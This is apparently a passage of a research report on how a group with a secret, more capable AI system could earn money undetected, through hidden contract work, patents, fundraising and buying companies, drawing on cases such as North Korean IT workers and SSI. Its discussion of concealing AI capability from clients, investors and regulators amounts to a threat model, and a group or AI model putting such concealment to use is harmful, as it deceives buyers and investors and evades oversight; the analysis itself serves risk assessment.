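For years, North Korean programmers have taken remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. They are the best-documented case of clients and employers paying for work without knowing who did it. A United Nations panel reported in 2024 that about 3,000 worked abroad and another 1,000 at home, and that together they earned $250 million to $600 million a year. That is about $60,000 to $150,000 each, ordinary pay for a programmer. The total is large because there were thousands of workers, each of whom had to find and keep a job.

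American court cases involve similar sums. In December 2024 prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that allegedly brought in at least $88 million in about six years, using at least 130 workers. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. That scheme made about $17 million in three years, or $55,000 per company.

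Employers and investigators mostly found these workers through problems unrelated to the quality of their work. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a programmer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. It caught him when his new company laptop started loading malware. When FBI agents searched Chapman's home, they found more than 90 laptops that companies had sent to their supposed employees. The workers had used the identities of real Americans, which left some of those Americans with false tax debts.

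A group that worked under its own names, loaded no malware and broke no sanctions would leave none of this evidence. But it could not reach the North Korean total the same way, because a few people cannot hold hundreds of jobs under their own names. The precedent therefore supports an income of hundreds of millions of dollars a year only for a group willing to commit identity fraud on a very large scale. When a group uses thousands of false identities, one mistake can lead investigators to many of them, as the laptops in Arizona did.

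### What clients and marketplaces can learn

Marketplaces commonly check a freelancer's identity documents and link the account to a bank account and tax details. A marketplace can tell from these checks who receives the money, but not whether that person or a computer did the work.

Some clients put questions about AI and data into their contracts, much like those in software buyers' security questionnaires. Clients who want to own the work they pay for also have a legal reason to ask, because American copyright does not protect material that an AI produced without enough human authorship. A truthful answer that the group uses AI would hardly stand out, since 76 percent of freelancers on Fiverr, another marketplace, use AI tools, according to 虎嗅网. But having to name the model would be as awkward as in software sales.

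Clients sometimes discover undisclosed AI work through its mistakes. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for an Australian government report, after a university researcher noticed that the report cited nonexistent works. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. A much better system would presumably not invent references, so clients would have less reason to check whether AI had been used.

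Each client sees only her own job. If it comes back in a day, she may assume that the contractor worked late or has a large team. The marketplace's staff can see every job on the account and the names of the people behind it. If five people delivered 400 complex projects a week in a dozen fields, the staff would probably suspect them of secretly subcontracting the work, and could ask them to explain how they did it.

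## Patenting and licensing inventions

A contractor earns one fee per job, but the owner of a patent can charge everyone who uses the invention, normally until 20 years after filing. A group with a secret AI capability can also keep earning from a patent after it has lost its lead. If the group files first, a laboratory that builds an equally good system a month later may find the same invention but can't sell it without the group's permission. In return, the group has to publish how the invention works, name a human inventor, and usually wait a long time for its money.

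### From an idea to a patent

The group first has to show that the invention works. A private group with $10,000 could afford to test a faster algorithm, which might take an afternoon, but not a new drug. Physical inventions take longer, even when an AI designs them. Chai Discovery, an American company whose models design antibodies, said in 2025 that it needed about two weeks to design an antibody and test in the laboratory whether it bound its target. But most molecules that bind a target never become drugs. Insilico Medicine, which also uses AI to design drugs, says that its 22 drug candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 13 months to reach the stage just before formal safety studies.

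The group might write the application in days, but the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) takes an average of 22 months to give a first substantive response, according to Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026). The USPTO reported an average of 14.8 months at the end of 2020.

Applicants to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) can pay for a fast track called Track One. According to Schermerhorn (2025), the extra fee is $4,515, or $1,806 for applicants with fewer than 500 employees, and the first response comes in about 2.7 months. The office takes an average of 47 days to decide whether to admit an application and admits 93 percent, according to USPTO's *Advancement of examination petitions*. MedPath's *USPTO Expands Fast-Track Patent Program to 20,000 Applications Annually* puts the time from admission to a final decision at 4.5 months, for a total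 of about six months. The office's own target is about 12 months, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *USPTO patent examination pilots recent changes*. The final decision may be a rejection, and if it is favourable, the applicant still has to pay a fee and wait some weeks for the patent.

The European Patent Office (EPO) first searches for earlier inventions, which took just over five months on average in 2025. Applicants can no longer speed up this search as of February 2026, according to Hoffmann Eitle's *Important update* (2026). They can still ask for a faster examination afterwards, and the EPO then aims to send its first report within three months, according to Mondaq's *EPO accelerated prosecution procedure PACE*. Even so, about a quarter of the patents the EPO granted in 2025 came more than 36 months after the applicant requested examination.

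| | US, standard | US, fast track | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First substantive response | 22 months | About 2.7 months | Just over 5 months (search report) |
| Decision | About 26 months | About 6 months | Three quarters of grants within 36 months of the request for examination |
| Publication | 18 months after first filing | At grant, if sooner | 18 months after first filing |

A group with a four-month lead would therefore lose it before either office was likely to grant a patent. The group could still secure priority by filing during the lead, because priority goes to whoever files first. An application filed on the first day of the lead would also stay confidential for 14 months after the lead ended. A fast grant would shorten that period, since the office publishes every patent it grants.

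Filing fees are small compared with the other costs. The fast track costs about $2,600 per application at the small-company rate, so a private group with $10,000 could file three if it paid no lawyer. Insiders with $10 million could pay the full fees on about 1,500 applications, nearly 8 percent of the 20,000 fast-track requests that the USPTO (2025) accepts each year. But under their employment contracts, their employer would normally own the inventions.

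### What drug licences pay

A group can license an invention before it applies for a patent. The Swiss company Helsinn licensed its treatment for nausea after chemotherapy to an American partner nearly two years before it first filed for a patent on the dose. The partner agreed to pay $11 million upfront, plus royalties. Buyers who sign this early risk the patent never being granted, so they will usually pay less.

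Drug companies announce licences by their headline value, the total of every payment the buyer might make, but the seller can count only on the upfront cash. The table gives both figures, as the companies announced them, for five deals on AI-designed drugs. Isomorphic Labs is a sister company of Google's DeepMind.

| Seller and buyer | Upfront | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic and Eli Lilly, January 2024 | $45 million | About $1.7 billion | 2.6% |
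| Isomorphic and Novartis, January 2024 | $37.5 million | About $1.2 billion | 3.0% |
| Insilico and Menarini, January 2025 | $20 million | Over $550 million | 3.6% |
| Insilico and Servier, January 2026 | Up to $32 million, including early research payments | Up to $888 million | 3.6% |
| Insilico and Eli Lilly, March 2026 | $115 million | About $2.75 billion | 4.2% |

The rest depends on clinical trials, approval and sales over a decade or more, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Buyers pay more upfront when the seller has better evidence. In 2023 Exelixis paid Insilico $80 million for a cancer drug that regulators had cleared for human trials. Menarini later paid a quarter of that for one at an earlier stage.

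The upfront payment also comes too late if the group's lead is short. If the laboratory work takes 13 months and a buyer needs six more to check the data and negotiate, the group gets its first payment after 19 months. A better AI might find the right molecule at once and cut the laboratory work to four months, but the first payment would still take ten months.

Isomorphic avoided most of this wait because Lilly and Novartis paid it to design molecules that did not yet exist. It is also the nearest precedent for insiders selling the results of an unreleased system. When it signed these deals, outsiders could not yet use AlphaFold 3, the model for predicting molecular structures that it had developed with DeepMind. But the capability was not secret, because DeepMind had publicly described the model's performance months earlier, and the buyers knew its famous predecessor. A private group asking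 for $45 million for molecules it had not yet designed would have no comparable evidence to show buyers.

In January 2026, Chai signed a deal giving Lilly access to its software on undisclosed terms. A secret group that sold access in this way would lose its lead.

Insiders may do better by using an invention themselves. Google said in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes algorithms, had found a better way to schedule work in its data centres. The method freed an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, and Google had used it for over a year before announcing it. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, 0.7 percent is worth $70 million a year, and the company doesn't have to patent or license the method to get it. A private group without data centres would have to sell the algorithm to a company that had them.

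### The human inventor

American patents require a human inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor on two applications, and in 2022 the appeals court for patent cases ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that an inventor must be a natural person. The British Supreme Court and the European Patent Office reached the same conclusion.

An inventor may still use AI. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, that may "generate ideas" for their users. But the user must have conceived the invention, which means having a "specific, settled idea" of the solution, detailed enough that building it would take only ordinary skill. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

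This is a problem for a group whose system invents things without much help. Suppose a researcher gives it only a general goal, such as a better battery, and gets back a complete design. Even if she studies the design until she understands every part, it is unsettled whether that makes her the person who conceived it. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the right ones, so her application would probably pass. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that under the guidance, examiners should be more willing to grant patents, but the case law behind it has not changed. A competitor with a lot of money at stake could therefore raise the question in court, where the patent would be weaker the more of the work the AI had done.

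Applicants must describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, but they normally don't have to explain how they found it. A group could therefore patent a battery without describing the AI that helped invent it. The group would have to name the real inventors, and each would have to sign a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor. Knowingly making a false declaration is a crime. The group must also tell the patent office any facts it knows to be material to whether the invention can be patented, which could include the AI's role if no person conceived the invention. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) concludes that companies need to document the human contribution. Those records would also show what the secret system contributed, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand to see them.

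### Choosing between secrecy and a patent

A company that sells goods made by a secret method can lose the right to patent that method. The chemical company Celanese made an artificial sweetener by a secret process in Europe and sold it in the United States. It applied for patents on the process more than a year after those sales began, and later accused a Chinese producer of infringing them. In *Celanese International Corporation v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit quoted an older ruling that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". It held the disputed patent claims invalid because of the earlier sales, even though these had not disclosed the process.

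A sale can bar a later patent even if the buyer has promised to keep the information secret, as the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Helsinn Healthcare S. A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc* (2019). Helsinn had received $11 million from an early licence to a partner bound by such a promise, and it lost a patent because of that deal.

Both companies lost because they had waited more than a year. Sales in the year before filing don't count against the inventor, so a group could earn money secretly through a four-month lead and still apply in time. With a two-year lead, it would have to choose between patenting and selling in secret for more than a year. If it sold films or programs made with a secret AI method, the year for patenting that method would presumably start with the first sale, as it did for Celanese's process, though courts do not seem to have decided such a case. European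 law has no general grace period, but secret use does not count against a later patent unless the public could have learned the invention from the goods.

Waiting also gives a rival time to file first. American law then protects an earlier secret user only if it had used the invention commercially for at least a year before the rival filed. A group four months ahead of its rivals would not qualify, so a rival with a patent could stop it from using its own invention.

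Keeping a trade secret is much simpler than patenting, because the owner doesn't have to file anything, name an inventor or publish the method. The protection lasts as long as the secret does, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. The law punishes theft, but it doesn't stop others from making the same discovery independently or working it out from a product on sale. A trade secret therefore loses its value when rivals with equivalent systems start making the same discoveries, while a patent does not. Trade secrets suit a manufacturing process or a way of training AI, but not a drug, because chemists can determine its structure once it is on sale. Dinsmore's *Federal Circuit Reiterates the Urgency of Opting for Patent Protection* argues that the Celanese ruling is a reason to choose early between patenting and secrecy.

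### Selling an idea without giving it away

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth before seeing it, but once she has seen it she has no need to pay. If a group claims to know how to double battery life, a battery maker will want proof before it pays, and the most convincing proof is the design.

Sellers usually file a patent application before showing an invention to a buyer, so that the buyer can't safely use what they see. A confidentiality agreement also helps, but large companies hesitate to sign one with a stranger because they may already be working on something similar. For some inventions, the seller can show results without revealing the method. A drug designer can send test data without the molecule's structure, and the battery maker could test a sealed cell.

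James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that even an inventor with no patent and no money has some bargaining power after revealing her idea to a company, because she can still tell a competitor. Suppose the idea is worth $100 million to a company that has it alone, and $30 million each to two companies that both have it. The first company would lose $70 million if she told a second, which might pay her up to $30 million, so the first can afford to outbid the second for her silence. Her bargaining power ends when rivals can find the idea for themselves, because they would no longer pay her for it.

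### The enzyme dispute and the 722 manuscripts

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, which it suspected could lead to a new gene-editing tool. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents searched genetic databases for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, then chose the 20 most interesting. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement, although nobody had yet shown what the system does.

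Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. He had also shared unpublished drafts about it with Claude. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN he could not prove otherwise and thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than they said. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

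A company trying to patent such a discovery would face the same questions from people with a financial reason to press them. In 2023, a biotechnology firm that Mestre once advised filed for a patent on a number of these enzymes, including ones he had found. An earlier filing can block a later patent on whatever it describes. Anthropic had told its agents to look for "interesting new examples" of a known type of enzyme, which sounds much more like a research plan than a settled idea. Any patent would probably have to rest on what the scientists worked out afterwards, so the claim that Claude made the discovery would weaken the patent, even though it is good publicity.

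Anthropic was suspected of using Mestre's data because it runs a service to which scientists send unpublished work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced a similar accusation in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A private group without users could not have taken ideas this way, but it might have to explain how it made its discovery without users' ideas.

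On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly produced by a model it has not released or named. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Computers had checked the proofs of only about 42 percent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

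The questions the model had answered also led several mathematicians to suggest that it was choosing its own problems. Some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that these mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI had said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it withheld the prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT responded that such claims should count as unverified until others could use the model. A group that announced many discoveries at once would probably face the same demand for access, which it could not meet without revealing its secret AI.

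An unknown group might not get that much attention. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Mathematics would also earn very little, because nobody can patent a theorem. The Navier–Stokes problem carries a $1 million prize, which the Clay Mathematics Institute pays no sooner than two years after publication. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing to solve it. OpenAI denies their allegations.

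Patents would be easier to trace than anonymous theorems because they name their inventors. If ten people split 1,500 applications equally, each would have 150 from a few months of work, while Thomas Edison received 1,093 American patents in his lifetime. Patent examiners would see the names first, but they must keep unpublished applications confidential. Competitors could count the applications once they were published, usually 18 months after filing, but by then a four-month lead would have ended more than a year earlier.

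## Raising money from investors without showing the technology

A group has to show a buyer at least some of an invention to license it, but investors sometimes pay after seeing much less. In September 2024 Safe Superintelligence (SSI) said it had raised $1 billion, less than three months after its founders announced the company. It had ten employees and no product. A trader who started with $10 million and bet full Kelly at a Sharpe ratio of 3 would need about a year to reach the same sum.

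### Why investors pay for work they can't inspect

Founders with a secret method face Arrow's problem of selling an idea without giving it away, so investors look for indirect evidence, starting with the founders' past work. Ilya Sutskever, SSI's best-known founder, had been OpenAI's chief scientist and helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current wave of AI. Business Day (2024) describes SSI's first funding round as an outsize bet on exceptional talent, made when investors were generally losing interest in companies doing long-term AI research.

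If Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz have already invested, a later investor may also take that as evidence that they checked the company, though they may not have checked it very well. Sequoia wrote off more than $210 million when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, even though FTX had a product to examine. Competition makes careful checking even harder. SSI was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion in February 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*, and two months later the valuation was $32 billion, so an investor who had spent those months on further checks would have paid 60 percent more.

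Venture capital firms also expect most of their investments to fail. Correlation Ventures, one such firm, studied more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65 percent lost money, while 4 percent returned at least ten times the investment. A simple calculation shows how small a chance of success can justify a large investment. Suppose an investor buys shares at a valuation of V, later rounds shrink her stake by a fraction d, and she wants R times her money back on average. If the company ends up worth W or nothing, she should invest when the probability of success is at least

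VR / (W × (1 − d)).

An investor might want 2.5 times her money, which is about 20 percent a year for five years, and expect her stake to shrink by half. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion, she needs to believe it has a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding to invest at SSI's 2024 valuation of $5 billion, and a 16 percent chance to invest at $32 billion. Nobody can measure such probabilities for a company with no product, so the founder's reputation can easily decide whether she invests.

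### From the first meeting to the money

The times below are rough figures for an ordinary American round.

| Step | Typical time | What investors learn | What founders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meetings | 1 to 4 weeks | The people, the field and the sum they want | Who is interested |
| Investors' own checks | 1 to 4 weeks | Former colleagues' opinions; perhaps a demonstration | What evidence investors want |
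| Term sheet, a mostly non-binding offer | 1 to 2 weeks | Whether anyone else is bidding | The price and the rights investors want |
| Legal checks and contracts | 3 to 6 weeks | Who owns the inventions and the shares | Any remaining conditions |
| Payment | Days | Where the money goes | How much arrives now and how much later |

Venture capital firms usually refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement before a first meeting, because they hear similar ideas from many people. Founders with a secret therefore have to say very little. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised money for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. One investor told The Information that she described an AI company with the best AI people but told investors she couldn't answer any questions.

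The legal checks are harder to avoid. Investors' lawyers normally ask whether the founders' former employers could claim the technology, and if the founders are insiders, an honest answer may end the deal.

An ordinary funding round takes two to four months, which is at least half of a four-month lead. But investors who have never seen the capability are not paying for it, so the round wouldn't necessarily fail if a rival caught up halfway through. Well-known founders can also raise money much faster. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Nvidia's $5 billion investment in SSI in July 2026 was arranged within weeks.

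### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

The table covers the largest rounds of the two companies. Most of the valuations come from unnamed sources.

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Staff | What the public had seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | 10 | A short mission statement |
| SSI, April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | About 20 | The same |
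| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | About 30 at its public launch in February | No product |
| SSI, July 2026 | $5 billion | Not disclosed | Over 50 a month later | No notable model or paper |

Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, said the company wanted its first investors to accept "a couple of years" of research before it brought anything to market, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Vet Sutskever’s Startup Reportedly Raises $1 Billion*. By the second round, Sutskever was telling associates that he had found a different approach from OpenAI's and that it showed early signs of promise, JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports. OODA Loop reports that the investment firm Greenoaks led that round with $500 million. Google's parent Alphabet, which competes with SSI, also invested, according to a single source in Reuters' *Alphabet,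 Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

It isn't known whether these investors saw promising experiments in private or only Sutskever's confidence. In the 2026 round, by contrast, Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, according to the joint statement by SSI and Nvidia (2026). SSI's largest investment so far came from a company that had looked at the work. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) calls the deal something of a public validation. But Nvidia had another reason to invest, since SSI will use the money partly to get Nvidia's computers. Some of the $5 billion will presumably return to Nvidia, and SSI can't spend that part on anything else.

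According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), SSI had raised more than $7 billion but released no notable models or papers. (The three rounds in the table total $8 billion, so at least one of these figures is imprecise.) A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, said a first model would come out within days, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

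Thinking Machines took a more conventional path. When neither it nor SSI had announced a product, The Decoder attributed both companies' valuations to their founders' reputations. In October 2025, Thinking Machines began selling Tinker, a service for adapting existing AI models. Nvidia made a "significant investment" in the company in March 2026 and agreed to supply at least one gigawatt of computing systems. In November, Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small, a model that customers can test for themselves, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

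Investors who fund a company because of who works there risk those people leaving. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025, and two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Several other new AI companies have sought or raised about $1 billion in 2026. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised roughly that much in March for AMI Labs, although he had argued publicly for its approach for years. Fortune (2026) reported in January that David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, had left to found Ineffable Intelligence, and press reports in February said he was raising about $1 billion. In August, Nolan (2026) listed a $1.1 billion round for River AI, which develops personal AI tools. It is too early to judge what these companies have produced with the money.

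### DeepMind's plan to leave Google

Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI before raising money, but DeepMind's founders tried to raise it while still working for Google, which had bought their company in 2014 for a reported $650 million. When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, Demis Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate unit. Alphabet's executives refused, partly because they considered AI too strategically important to give up.

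According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, DeepMind's founders planned in 2016 and 2017 to seek $5 billion in pledges and leave Google. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman got LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, a pledge that Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) also reports. DeepMind had no customers outside Google, and its trading project never made money, so an independent DeepMind would have depended on investors like Hoffman for years.

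Their advisers warned them that their employment terms could restrict them and that Google owned their work. Without Google's consent, Hoffman would have been funding a team that had to rebuild its systems without its old code, data or computers, and even that depended on enough of the staff being free to join. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go, but Google never did.

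The episode suggests that insiders can get very large promises of money based on a capability they don't own. Hoffman's promise is better evidence than a stranger's would be, because he was a technology investor who knew the field. But nobody has shown that he would have paid if Google had objected, and the founders had been promised only a fifth of the sum they wanted.

Insiders who leave to start their own company risk a lawsuit or criminal charges. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in January 2016 to found a company, which Uber agreed to buy seven months later. Google's sister company Waymo sued, and Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but a presidential pardon spared him from serving the sentence. California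 generally lets employees leave for a competitor, but they can't take an employer's secrets with them, including memorized ones. They can keep using their general skills, though courts often struggle to distinguish those skills from trade secrets.

Time is also a problem for insiders who take nothing. If they need three months to raise money and then five to rebuild the system, a four-month lead ends four months before they have anything to use.

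### What the money costs

The most obvious drawback is that the founders give up part of the company. If SSI's reported valuations include the new money, it sold 20 percent for the first $1 billion and 6.25 percent for the next $2 billion, which would have left the original owners with 75 percent. Investors usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders receive anything if the company is sold at a low price. They can commonly also veto a sale of the company or the creation of new shares that would rank ahead of theirs.

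Investors' right to information matters more to a group with a secret. The National Venture Capital Association's model contract gives larger investors regular accounts and a right to inspect the company, but lets the company withhold trade secrets. Even ordinary accounts would show a computing bill that didn't fit the group's stated business. A director can see far more. Under the law of Delaware, where most American startups register, a director can generally demand any company information she reasonably needs for her job. Founders with enough bargaining power can limit the board's control, and Murati reportedly kept enough votes to outvote all the other directors combined, but an outvoted director still has the right to that information.

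American companies that raise money under the most common exemption from public registration must file Form D with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the directors, the executives and the amount raised, but doesn't describe the technology or give the valuation. Some startups use a different exemption and file nothing. British companies have to report new shares publicly, and a 2014 regulatory filing shows that Hassabis owned 21 percent of DeepMind.

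The press often learns more from people than from filings. SSI declined to disclose its first valuation, but Reuters got it from sources. Each additional investor brings partners, lawyers and analysts who know something about the company, and any of them may talk, as Baker did about the launch date.

### When silence becomes fraud

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to private companies as well as public ones. When someone buys or sells shares, it prohibits false statements about important facts and half-truths, which are statements that mislead by leaving out something important.

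In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence does not break this part of the rule. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and new international limits on sulphur in ship fuel threatened that business. Macquarie's share price fell about 41 percent in 2018 after it announced that customers were giving up storage, and investors sued because it had not warned them about the limits. The Court held that they had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. It did not decide whether silence could count as part of a fraudulent scheme under other parts of the rule.

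A group selling shares in a software company could therefore probably stay silent about how it writes its programs. Saying that forty engineers wrote them would be a lie. If it said that its engineers used AI tools, when a secret system did nearly everything, a court might call that a half-truth. Investors are likely to ask, and the contract usually contains promises that the company owns its technology and has not misled them. Insiders whose employer owns the system could not honestly make the promise about ownership.

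In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors the opposite lie. They alleged that he raised over $40 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed most of them by hand.

Hiding a strength also harms different people than hiding a weakness does. A new investor who buys shares without knowing about a valuable system pays too little and may gain from the group's silence. An existing shareholder who unknowingly sells her shares back to the company for too little loses. Insiders who buy from her generally have to disclose what they know or not buy. In 2011 the SEC accused Stiefel Laboratories, a family-owned drug company, of buying back shares from employees at low prices without telling them that outside investors had valued the company far higher. A secret group that bought out its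 early backers just before revealing its system would probably face a similar case.

### Who could raise money this way

Raising money from investors may be the fastest way for famous researchers to get a billion dollars, and they can do it without proving that they have a secret capability. But having one may not help them much, because investors who can't inspect the work can't tell a real breakthrough from a confident founder's hunch, and may value both the same.

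An unknown private group would have a much harder time. DeepMind's founders were little known when they looked for money in 2010, and investors kept asking what their product was. Hassabis got a second meeting with the investor Peter Thiel by talking about chess, and in early 2011 Thiel's firm put in a little over $2 million. First rounds for ordinary American startups are still usually a few million dollars. A round that size would be hundreds of times the private group's $10,000, but only a small fraction of what SSI got.

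A private group could show investors its results instead of its system. An audited trading record or a few months of software revenue would be hard to fake and would reveal little about the method. But the group would first have to earn those profits or revenue, and investors would then ask how such a small group had done it.

Raising money also reveals that the group is working on something. SSI makes job candidates who visit put their phones in a cage that blocks signals and discourages employees from naming it on LinkedIn, according to JNS. Its method is still not public after two years, although Globes reports that unnamed experts guess its models keep learning after training. But its founders, investors and plans to buy far more computing power are public, and rivals can see whom it hires. They can't infer from its first $3 billion that SSI has a secret capability, since investors might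 have invested as much without one. Nvidia's investment after seeing the research is somewhat better evidence.

Executives at an established AI company can raise money less conspicuously by pointing to its released models and existing customers, without mentioning a much better system they are keeping to themselves. Investors already assume that such companies have unreleased models. But the money, like insiders' other earnings, would belong to the company.

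## Buying existing companies

A new software company or contractor needs months to win customers, but a group with enough money from investors or trading can buy a company that already has them. The group also gets the company's staff, licences, equipment and records, which may include years of data for training or testing an AI system. Aries Global (2026), a London firm that buys business software companies, bases its strategy on the view that AI makes products cheaper to build while customers become harder and more expensive to win.

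A purchase can also give new products a plausible origin. If a firm with 200 staff and twenty years of sales releases a much better accounting package, its customers will probably assume that its programmers wrote it, although the programmers would know that they hadn't.

Buying a company's shares may not secure everything the group wants. Staff can resign, and large clients' contracts often let them leave if their supplier changes hands. Licences usually depend on who owns the company. For example, anyone taking a quarter or more of an American stockbroker has to apply at least 30 days beforehand to FINRA, which supervises brokers.

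The main drawback is that the group must spend a lot before it earns anything. Government-backed loans for buying small American businesses typically require the buyer to put in 10 percent, so a private group with $10,000 could buy a firm worth about $100,000, which might employ one or two people. Insiders with $10 million could borrow another $10 million and buy a $20 million company. Either group would need money from another route to buy anything larger.

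### From the first offer to ownership

The times below are rough figures for an American purchase.

| Step | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| First approach | Weeks or months; the owner can refuse | Weeks or months of talks with the board |
| Due diligence | 1 to 3 months | About a month, because much is already public |
| Loans | Arranged during due diligence | Arranged before the announcement |
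| Merger filing | None below $133.9 million, otherwise usually a 30-day wait | Usually 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer |
| Owners' consent | Signatures | A tender offer of 10 or 20 business days, or a vote after two or three months |
| Typical total | 3 to 6 months | 4 to 9 months |

Due diligence is the buyer's examination of the target's accounts, contracts, taxes and lawsuits. An AI system could read the documents in a day, but the seller would still have to find them, answer questions and agree with the buyer on who pays if something turns out to be wrong.

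Buyers and sellers in large deals must notify the two American antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They must then wait 30 days, as Lewis Rice's *FTC increases HSR thresholds and filing fees for 2026* explains. According to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*, deals below $133.9 million don't require a filing, while deals above $535.5 million require one regardless of the companies' size. Between those figures, it depends on how large the two companies are. The filing fee runs from $35,000 to $2.46 million, which is trivial next to the price of the deal. A request for more documents is a much bigger burden, because it can add many months.

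A buyer whose stake in a listed company passes 5 percent must publicly report where the money came from and what it plans to do. To get the rest, the buyer can ask shareholders to vote on a merger or make a tender offer, which invites them all to sell at a stated price. In April 2026 the SEC cut the minimum length of some tender offers from 20 business days to 10. For takeovers, the shorter period covers only offers negotiated with the target to buy every share for a fixed cash price, according to Taft's *SEC Shortens Minimum Offer Period for Certain Tender Offers*. Debevoise's *SEC Exemptive Order Reduces Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026) adds that strict disclosure requirements apply. A friendly cash buyer could therefore finish within about a month of announcing the deal, but would first have to negotiate it and arrange the money.

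If the buyer is foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States may also review the deal for national security risks. It has 45 days for a review and normally up to another 45 for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. Foreign investors in an American group can sometimes trigger a review too.

Shareholders of a listed company also expect a premium over the market price, commonly 20 to 40 percent. On 29 October 2026 Thrive Holdings, an investment company backed by OpenAI, agreed to buy the American home alarm company ADT for $10 a share. That was 45.6 percent above the price two days earlier, according to Infobae's *Un fondo respaldado por OpenAI comprará ADT, la empresa de alarmas* (2026). Shareholders will receive $7.6 billion, of which the premium is about $2.4 billion, so Thrive has to increase ADT's value by that much to break even.

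Even if Thrive automated ADT's call centres, it would probably still need ADT to win more customers or cut other costs. ADT had roughly 4,000 customer care staff at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Why AI Investors Are Buying ADT, Accountants and Call Centers*. If each costs $60,000 a year and AI replaced them all at no cost, ADT would save $240 million a year. If ADT is valued at eight times its yearly profit, those savings would add $1.9 billion to its value.

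### Automating a services firm

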